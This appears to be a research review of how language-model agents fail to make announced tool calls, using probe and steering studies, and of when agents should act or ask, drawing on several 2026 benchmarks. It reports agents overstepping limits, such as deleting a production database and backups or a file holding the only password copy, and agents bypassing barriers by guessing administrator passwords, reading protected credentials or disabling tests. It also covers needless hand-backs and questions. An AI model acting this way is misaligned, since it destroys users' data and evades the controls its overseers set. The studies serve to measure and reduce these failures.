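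When a benchmarker finds a serving fault, the affected runs shouldn't count as failures of the model. *ToolFailBench* (2026), which studies how models skip tools and ignore or invent tool results, excluded one model because a fault in its chat template or in the conversion of tokens back into text produced invalid output. It also excluded two other models that skipped tools from the main ranking, but still reported their results.

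## Recognising that a tool is needed and not calling it: evidence from inside small models

Saved raw output can show that a model announced an action and then ended its turn, but not why it left out the call. The model may not have recognised that it needed a tool, or it may have recognised the need without this affecting what it wrote. Cheng, Fan and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) by examining the internal activity of four small open-weight models. They concluded that most wrong decisions about tools arise between recognition and action, and called this a "knowing-doing gap".

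### Which problems need a tool

Earlier studies usually decided whether a question needed a tool without considering which model had to answer it. Cheng and colleagues label each question separately for each model. The model attempts the question ten times without tools, with some randomness in its output. They label the tool as necessary for that model if any of the ten answers is wrong, and as unnecessary otherwise.

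This standard is strict, because a model that solves a problem 95% of the time still has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The definition also doesn't depend on whether the tool would help. A calculator will fix most arithmetic errors, but a web search may return the same misconception that caused the model's error.

The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. They had a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. The table shows the share of all questions on which each model's decision about whether to call the tool didn't match its need for it.

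| Model | Arithmetic: needed, not called | Arithmetic: called without need | TruthfulQA: needed, not called | TruthfulQA: called without need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 17.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 18.7% | 23.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 15.9% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 20.1% | 12.7% |

The mismatch rates, which count both missing and unneeded calls, were 26.5 to 54.0% for arithmetic and 30.8 to 41.8% for TruthfulQA. Only the missing calls resemble an agent that fails to act. On arithmetic problems that required the calculator, the two Llama models left out the call about three-quarters of the time. Qwen3-8B left it out 24% of the time, and 92% of its arithmetic mismatches were calls it didn't need.

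### Linear probes

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on saved hidden states without changing the model. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

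Here **h** is the hidden state, **w** the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Moving the hidden state in the direction defined by **w** raises *p*. If the probe works on examples it wasn't trained on, the hidden state contains the information in an easily readable form, but this doesn't prove that the model uses it.

Cheng and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on the model's hidden states from just before it responds. The need probe predicts whether the model needs the tool, and the action probe predicts whether it will call the tool. They scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. They treated scores of 0.3 to 0.5 as moderate to good.

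The action probe reached 0.4 across most layers and positions in nearly every model. The need probe reached it at many layers and positions for arithmetic, but at far fewer for TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because hard factual questions, unlike hard sums, often look like easy ones. If so, the need probe may partly detect long expressions and large numbers rather than the model's own estimate of what it can solve.

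### Two directions at nearly a right angle

The cosine similarity of the two weight lists measures how closely their directions agree:

cos θ = (**w**ₙ · **w**ₐ) / (‖**w**ₙ‖ ‖**w**ₐ‖)

The subscripts stand for need and action. A value of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are orthogonal (at right angles). If the model based its calls directly on the need signal, the directions should be similar, because a stronger need signal would also push the model towards a call. If they are orthogonal, strengthening the need signal doesn't change the action probe's prediction.

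The directions partly aligned in some middle layers, especially in the Qwen models on arithmetic. But they were nearly orthogonal in the late layers at the last token before the response, where the model computes its next token. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in the larger Llama-3.1-70B, with final-layer similarities of −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for TruthfulQA.

A similarity near zero is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. Needing a tool and calling it were also only loosely related in the models' behaviour. For arithmetic, the counts imply a correlation between needing the calculator and calling it of about 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.22 for Qwen3-8B. Probes trained to predict two loosely related things tend to point in different directions, so the low similarity partly reflects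 this weak correlation. The drop in similarity from the middle to the late layers is more informative, because the labels are the same in every layer.

### Where the mismatches arise

For each question, Cheng and colleagues compared whether the model needed the tool, what the need probe predicted at the last token and layer, and whether the model called the tool. When the probe was right but the model's action was wrong, they assigned the error to the step from recognition to action. This was "by far the largest error category" on both sets of questions in both models they analysed this way, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Many of these errors occurred even when the probe was almost certain.

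Another result allows a rough estimate of the share of mismatches that arise after the model has recognised whether it needs a tool. When Cheng and colleagues made Qwen3-8B follow the need probe on arithmetic, the mismatch rate fell from 41.58% to 9.42%. If the remaining mismatches are the probe's mistakes, faulty recognition explains at most 9.42 of the original 41.58 percentage points, so at least 77% of the mismatches arose after recognition. But Qwen3-8B mostly made unnecessary calls on arithmetic, so this figure largely describes a model using a calculator for sums it can do without one.

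The tracing also assumes that the probe's prediction matches what the model recognised. The researchers trained the probe to match the need labels, but did not train the model's behaviour to match them. With an accurate probe, the tracing will therefore attribute most errors to the later step, even if the model never uses the information the probe reads.

Intervening on a model's hidden state gives better evidence than predicting from it. When Cheng and colleagues shifted the hidden state along the action direction, both models made all of the missing calculator calls. On TruthfulQA, the shift produced the missing call in 98.4% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 66.2% for Qwen3-8B. The models could therefore usually write the call they had left out. Cheng and colleagues didn't run this test along the need direction, because no output directly shows what a model has recognised. They acknowledge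 that the evidence from the need probe is only correlational.

### From missing calls to announced ones

A model that skips the calculator may just give an answer, which is different from announcing a calculation and then stopping. Cheng and colleagues don't count such announcements. Yang and colleagues use an omission label for declared calls that never happen, so the label would not apply to a wrong answer that doesn't mention a tool.

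In a side experiment that comes closer to testing this, they asked each model to state whether it needed a tool, yes or no, and then to answer the question. The statements correlated only weakly with actual need (at most 0.23). On arithmetic, the models contradicted their statements in 2% to 20% of cases. On TruthfulQA, the rate ranged from zero for Llama-3.1-8B, which said "no" every time and never searched, to 36% for Qwen3-4B. These rates count both a "yes" without a call and a "no" followed by one, so they are only an upper limit on how often a model said it needed a tool and didn't call it. Asking for the statement also changed whether the model called the tool in up to 49% of cases.

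In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed behaviour much closer to unexecuted announcements. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 2,250 single-step test tasks, including calculations, lookups and predicting what a piece of code prints. In one condition, they prompted the model to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting.

| Model | Calls with the default prompt | Calls when told to reason first | Accuracy, default → reasoning first |
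|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,708 | 2 | 79.5% → 31.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4,377 | 0 | 83.1% → 47.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,211 | 1,589 | 93.7% → 92.0% |

Sun and colleagues report that the Llama models described their intention to call a tool but never produced a valid call. This resembles the behaviour OpenAI warned about when it said that asking early Codex models for preambles could make them stop. The result also fits the idea that training on conversations teaches models to end a turn with text, but doesn't test it. Since the totals include only valid calls, a call that the model wrote in the wrong format or that the parser missed would look the same as no call.

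The models' hidden states still contained a strong signal of whether a task needed a tool. Sun and colleagues measured it by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random task that needs a tool than to a random task that doesn't. Chance is 0.5, and the AUROC was 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.94 for Llama-3.3-70B.

They then used the probe to choose the opening sentence of the model's response. If the probe detected a need for a tool, the response began "I need to use a tool for this question", and the model continued from there. On 450 tasks that each required a chain of three calls, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's total calls from 985 to 1,789 and its accuracy from 62.4% to 80.3%. So a sentence about using a tool can make a call more likely, perhaps because a short, definite statement leaves less room to continue in prose than open-ended reasoning does.

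### Coding prompts

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of coding requests for Qwen3-8B that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss". They kept the pairs in which the verb decided whether the response began with a tool call or with text, and averaged the difference between each pair's hidden states at layer 24 to get a vector. Adding this vector made the model begin with a call on every held-out "discuss"-type prompt, and subtracting it removed the call on every "write"-type prompt.

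The vector also worked in recorded customer-service conversations with many turns and tools, though less reliably. Adding it produced a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model had originally written text, and subtracting it removed 36.7% of the calls. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

Gong and colleagues found that the tool instructions in the prompt create a strong tendency to call a tool, and that analysis verbs like "discuss" suppress it. The average probability of a call was 85% with a neutral request and 0.4% with an analysis verb. A similar effect could explain why Claude sometimes takes a request for suggestions literally and makes no edits.

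The method uses only the first token of the response, so it can't yet explain why a model writes "I'll run the tests now" and then doesn't run them. Responses A and B in the leap-day example begin with the same sentence, so both would count as decisions not to call a tool, even though A goes on to run the tests. Cheng and colleagues also probe the model only before the response begins. The important point in an unexecuted announcement is the end of the sentence, where the model either starts a call or ends its turn.

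Researchers could save the hidden states from many coding runs at the point where the model either calls the tool or fails to, and train a probe to distinguish the two outcomes. If shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction made the model call the tool in runs where it otherwise would not, this would be good evidence that the failure arises at that point. They should also probe earlier positions, since *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that probes can detect a decision to call a tool before the model's visible reasoning begins.

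### Longer tasks

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a similar gap appears over many steps in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. In 200 runs totalling 3,194 decisions, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had to cross a grid, collect a key and open a door. The researchers used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the difference in value between the best move under those estimates and the move the model made. It averaged 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it reasoned.

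The size of this improvement is uncertain. There were only four possible moves, and the inferred values predicted the model's move in 29% of held-out cases before reasoning and 45% after. Okcu and colleagues also edited hidden states that their probes could read well, but this gave them little control over the move. Inserting reasoning text from a different decision changed the move much more. A probe can therefore read information that has little influence on what the model does, and this is also the main doubt about the need probe.

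*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite failure in coding agents, which kept acting after they had enough evidence to stop. The study added obstacles to repair tasks, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agents gathered enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs, but in 33.5% they continued until they reached the limit of 80 steps. Adding a tool for escalating the problem to a person, with instructions for using it, reduced this kind of failure from 34.0% to 6.7%. The study covers eight frontier models, so a mismatch between evidence and action isn't limited to small models. However, it measures the evidence in the agents' logs, not in their hidden states.

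### Training models to close the gap

Training on correct examples can improve a model's answers without making it more selective about tools. Sun and colleagues trained three models on 900 examples in which the model answered directly if it could and called a tool if it couldn't. Accuracy rose by two to three points, but Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B made slightly more calls, even though the models already called tools too often before training. With 6,000 examples, Qwen3-4B's average rose from 0.94 calls per task to 1.00.

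In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address missing tool calls, which they call the "Lazy Agent" failure. Their method adds a vector to the hidden state when a probe detects a need for a tool and subtracts it when the probe detects none. They compared it with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Called when needed | Called when not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11% | 15% |
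| LoRA training | 58% | 46% |
| Probe-guided vector | 35% | 5% |

The original model was no more likely to call a tool on requests that needed one than on requests that didn't, although a probe could separate the two groups almost perfectly. The researchers had created the groups with filtering rules, so differences in wording may have made them easy to separate. LoRA recovered more of the missing calls but added many unnecessary ones. With the vector, the model was more selective but still missed about two-thirds of the necessary calls.

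One explanation Wang and colleagues suggest is that the tokens that open a tool call compete with ordinary text at the start of the response. If the response begins with text, the model may continue in prose even though its hidden state encodes the need for a tool. This would fit unexecuted announcements well, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the failed responses mentioned a tool.

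Reinforcement learning can change behaviour more directly because it rewards what the model does. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied Google's Gemma 2 models in games where the player must find the most rewarding of several buttons. The models reasoned correctly 87% of the time. Even when they did, they chose the best button tried so far in 64% of cases, though they should often have explored others. Training the models on their own reasoning, with rewards from the game, narrowed the gap between their reasoning and their choices.

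The effect of reinforcement learning on tool use depends on what the reward measures. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematical problems raised the number of executable calls from below one per attempt to about one and improved accuracy on a number puzzle. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) gave a computer-use agent a bonus for using tools. Tool use on spreadsheet tasks rose from 0.03 to 0.33 within 23 training steps, but accuracy on new tasks didn't improve. Almost all calls ran without an error, yet none of 23 find-and-replace calls made the right change.

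*ToolVision* (2026) trains models to use image tools. It first compares the model's results with and without tools, then adds a reward for successful tool use only on questions where the tools helped. Cheng and colleagues define need in a similar way. For a coding agent, the reward would also have to check whether each announced action is followed by the corresponding call, and none of these studies trained a model with such a reward.

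## When asking first is right: DelegationBench and the cost of acting too readily

Rewarding agents for carrying out every action they announce would also reward an agent that writes "I'll delete the old database now" and then deletes it without permission. An agent should usually ask before an action like that, so an evaluator who counts a failure every time an agent hands control back to the user will penalise some careful agents.

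### Reasons to stop

An agent may need to ask because the user hasn't authorised the action, the request is ambiguous, or a mistake would be irreversible. These reasons often coincide. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system. The instruction didn't limit the agent to that copy, and the agent deleted the company's production database and backups.

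Ji and colleagues wrote 69 kinds of routine maintenance task, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, with 32 versions of the instruction for each. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether the target is on a contained system or a shared production one. Across five combinations of model and harness, agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. They were only slightly less ready to act when there were signs that a mistake would spread to production.

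Asking also has drawbacks. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. People who approve nearly everything may stop reading the prompts, and then even a necessary question would do little to protect them.

### Judging an action and taking it

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compares what models say they would do with what they do. It has 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each contains an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, the user wants the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action either moves a thumbnail to the Trash or deletes it permanently.

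Three computer-science students labelled every scenario, and the correct response is the one that at least two of them chose. They were unanimous on 79 scenarios and had no majority on seven. On the other 70, nearly half of the total, one student disagreed with the response counted as correct.

Pochampally ran ten models on 48 of the scenarios, five times each, under two conditions. In the judging condition, the model saw the proposed action and chose a response. In the acting condition, it received the same scenario as a task, without the proposed action, and had 15 simulated tools and up to three turns. On any turn, it could ask a question instead of calling a tool. The last two columns below cover the 29 scenarios in which a model could infer every argument of the call from the text.

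| Model | Asked permission when judging | Asked permission when acting | Chose to act when judging | Called the proposed tool when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% | 45.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% | 61.4% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% | 64.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% | 64.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 23.4% | 5.7% | 62.6% | 84.0% |
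| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% | 72.4% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5% | 12.5% | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8% | 4.6% | 70.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0% | 0.4% | 68.8% | 77.1% |

Every model asked less often when acting than when judging. The Gemini and Qwen models also took the action much more often than they approved it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, approved the proposed action in fewer than half of its judgements but called the tool in more than four-fifths of its runs.

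That explanation doesn't fit all ten models. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-OSS-120B and the three GPT-5.6 models asked for permission less often when acting than when judging, but they also called the proposed tool less often than their judgements implied. Their other runs must have ended some other way, such as with an explanation, a refusal or a request for a missing fact. That can be the right outcome. For example, one user in the benchmark asks the agent to review tomorrow's calendar for conflicts and report what it finds. A model shown a proposed change to the calendar has a reason to ask for permission, but an agent with tools can report the conflict and leave the calendar alone.

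The judging prompt also mentions permission explicitly and the acting prompt doesn't, which could by itself make models more cautious when judging. Pochampally changed several things like this at once and acknowledges that the experiment can't show which caused the drop. The experiment also compares how often models asked, without establishing how many of the questions they didn't ask were necessary.

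Even so, the result gives good reason to distrust tests that only ask a model what it would do. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched the students' labels more often than any other model (73.4%), yet it hardly ever asked when it had tools. Pochampally wrote a three-line program that searches for risky words and for phrases about missing information. It matched the students' labels on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models, although its decision changed in only nine of the 48 matched pairs.

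Models did far better when the prompt contained a written policy on which actions need approval. Three of them then chose correctly in 97.3 to 100% of cases, averaged over those where they should act and those where they should ask. All six of their errors were unnecessary questions. This supports OpenAI's advice to define what each request authorises when prompting GPT-5.6.

When a model in the acting condition ended by asking for permission, Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." If the model had asked a yes-or-no question, it then called the tool in 117 of 120 cases. It did so only a third of the time after asking about timing, and 65% of the time after offering a choice between alternatives, because "yes" doesn't answer those questions. The fixed replies in OpenHands and Inspect have the same limitation.

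### Whether a call matches the intended action

To score the acting condition, Pochampally had to decide whether each call carried out the proposed action. A rule that required identical arguments accepted only 59% of the 1,011 calls to the proposed tool, and most of the rejected calls differed only in format. A looser program, which ignored differences such as two ways of writing the same calendar time, accepted 89%.

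Two members of Pochampally's lab then reviewed a sample of 200 calls without knowing which model had made them or what the strict rule had decided. One estimated that 93.9% of the calls in the acting condition did what the proposal intended, and the other estimated 96.0%. The reviewers agreed on 97% of the sample, but kappa was only 0.69, because two people who accept nearly everything will often agree by chance. They disagreed on cases such as a reworded profile biography. In six calls, the agent did something narrower or safer than the proposal, and both reviewers labelled these actions as different but safer.

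The strict rule would also have supported the false conclusion that the models that most often judged it right to act were the least likely to carry out the action (rank correlation −0.76). When corrected with the reviewers' labels, the correlation shrank to −0.21 for one reviewer and −0.39 for the other. Similarly, a program that counts unexecuted announcements by searching for a matching call would, if it matched too strictly, report many actions as missing that the agent had carried out in slightly different terms.

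### Agents that do more than the user asked

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the opposite error, in which an agent completes a harmless request but also does something the user didn't authorise. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of the production passwords. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

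The benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Qu and colleagues kept a scenario only if a scripted reckless agent triggered more violations in it than a scripted cautious one. A program then checked each real run for forbidden changes and for reads of sensitive files. The table shows the share of runs with at least one violation for the three models that ran in all four products.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
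|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The product made more difference than the model. Sonnet overstepped in 27.7% of its runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands. Despite this caution, OpenHands had the highest average completion rate, 74.8% compared with 69.9 to 73.5% for the others. Qu and colleagues credit its habit of asking whether to continue. But they had switched off confirmation prompts in the products and don't report how often the agents asked, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

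The violation rates for the three products other than OpenHands are probably somewhat too high. Two people checked 50 runs and confirmed 19 of the 25 violations that the program had reported. All six false alarms came from one category of scenario. That category never produced a violation in OpenHands, but it accounted for roughly 13 to 22% of the violations in the other products when the benchmark was repeated.

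Qu and colleagues also tested whether agents overstep less when the prompt states what they may do. They ran Claude Code on 76 pairs of prompts that differed only in a block of text defining what the user had consented to.

| Model in Claude Code | With the consent text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

These differences are large, but they come from a small, hand-picked set, and repeating MiniMax's run without the text gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In the 500-scenario benchmark, runs with and without explicit limits differed by only about three percentage points for the two models with published figures, which could be chance. Stating the limits probably helps, but less than the first experiment suggests. It also means the test measures only whether an agent follows written limits, which users rarely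 provide.

DelegationBench counts only executed actions as violations. An agent that wrote "I'll delete the old passwords now" and then stopped would pass, so this fault could make a less useful agent look safer.

### Stopping when the environment is broken

Sometimes further work cannot help, and Chen and colleagues studied agents that kept acting after they had enough evidence to stop. They took 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and introduced twelve kinds of fault. Six were lasting barriers that only a person could remove, such as a read-only file system. Three prevented testing but still allowed useful edits, two were temporary and cleared on a retry, and in the last, the reported bug was already gone. To handle both the temporary and the lasting faults, an agent has to retry after an error but hand the task to a person if the barrier remains.

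For each fault, the researchers defined in advance what counted as enough evidence. If the source files belong to the system administrator, for example, the agent has enough evidence once an edit has been refused and it has either checked who owns the files or failed to change their permissions. When barriers were lasting, agents had enough evidence after 7.5 steps on average, then made another 38.9 tool calls. They could have ended the run honestly at any time by submitting the task as unverified.

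Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 ran into a limit in about 90% of these runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra never did. Some agents also tried to bypass the barrier by guessing administrator passwords, reading protected credentials or disabling tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash made such an attempt in 18% of its runs. All detected attempts came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

Giving agents a tool for escalating to a person cut the average number of further calls from 38.9 to 17.5. The share of runs with an unsafe attempt once the evidence was available fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. But the tool also led to ten premature escalations in a sandbox that would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of these came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

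A useful hand-over must also tell the person what to do. A language model judged 74.1% of the agents' tickets sufficient to act on. Nearly all of them named the fault and the help needed, but 35.7% did not fully describe what the agent had already changed or tested.

### Acting and asking in one table

Whether a hand-back is a failure depends on whether the agent needed to ask:

| | Asking was warranted | Asking was not warranted |
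|---|---|---|
| **The agent asks** | Justified question | Needless hand-back |
| **The agent acts** | Overreach, or a lucky guess | Justified action |

Many benchmarks record only whether the agent solved the task. If nobody answers the agent's questions, it scores zero whether it asks for a good reason or hands the task back needlessly, while a lucky guess scores as much as a justified action. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks warrant a question and a guess is right a quarter of the time. An agent that always acts gains five points on those tasks, while one that always asks gains none. The 15 wrong guesses don't lower the score, even if one of them deleted a database. A developer who selects or trains models by this score will therefore favour those that act when they should ask.

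*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is a fairer test because it lets the agent ask for missing information and penalises both needless questions and unresolved gaps. It removes or obscures three to five pieces of information in each task and gives the agent a tool that supplies one when the agent asks about it specifically. Its score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that target a real gap) and recall (the share of gaps that the agent resolves). An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%.

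On software tasks, the four models tested scored between 29.9% and 41.1%. GPT-5.4 asked few questions, just over half of them relevant, and resolved 27% of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 35%, but only about a quarter of its questions were relevant. With all the information, the models solved 67 to 85% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, compared with 1 to 9% when they had to ask for it. The drop is this large partly because the benchmark requires an agent to resolve every gap to pass. With an average of 3.8 gaps per task, an agent that had an independent 35% chance of resolving each gap would resolve them all in about 2% of attempts.

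Needless questions are also a problem. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, only 24% of 609 questions concerned something the user had left out. Another 53% concerned requirements the user had already stated, and the rest had nothing to do with any requirement. Training can reduce the number of needless questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, rewarded a small model for asking questions that affect the outcome and that users can answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate on underspecified software issues while asking 41% fewer questions.

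### When nobody can answer

A defender of benchmarks without a user can reply that a question has no value if the task is fully specified and nobody is there to answer it. A formula from Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, helps to show when this is right. They define the value of an action as

*Q* = *p*(success) − λ*c* − η*p*(critical error)

Here *c* is the cost of the interaction, a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorisation, and λ and η set how much the cost and the error count. To estimate each action's value, Liu and colleagues saved 1,036 decision points from agents' runs, tried each available kind of action from the same saved state, and recorded what followed. The same method could help an evaluator decide whether a question was warranted.

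In an invented example, running some tests and deleting a database each have a 90% chance of completing the user's task, whether or not the agent asks first. Asking carries a penalty of 0.1. The deletion has a 10% chance of being a critical error unless the user confirms it, and η is 20.

| Action | Act at once | Ask, and the user answers | Ask, and nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
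| Delete the database | −1.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

It is always best to run the tests without asking, and a question that nobody answers wastes the whole run. Almost all actions in SWE-bench and NL2Repo-Bench are like this, since the agent works on a disposable copy of the project. So when GPT-5 asked whether to proceed on NL2Repo-Bench, it handed control back needlessly. Its question may not even qualify as a request for permission. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how users want their agents to interact with them, counts a generic "shall I continue?" as stopping for approval only if it refers to a specific action.

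The reply still holds if the specification has gaps, as some in NL2Repo-Bench apparently do. Nobody is available to fill them, so the agent's best option is to make a reasonable assumption and state it in its report. An instruction never to ask the user makes sense in this setting, but a high score there is no evidence that the agent would ask before deleting a customer's data.

The deletion is different because stopping is better than acting even when nobody answers (−0.1 against −1.1). A score that counts only solved tasks does not show this, because it sets both λ and η to zero. Stopping can also help when a person reads the message later. In a follow-up experiment, Chen and colleagues added a monitor that reminded Qwen3-Coder-30B to review its options once it had enough evidence of a lasting barrier. If the model then asked for help, a script repaired the environment and let it continue.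 The reminders raised the share of runs with an accepted request from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share of tasks solved from 7.6% to 21.8%.
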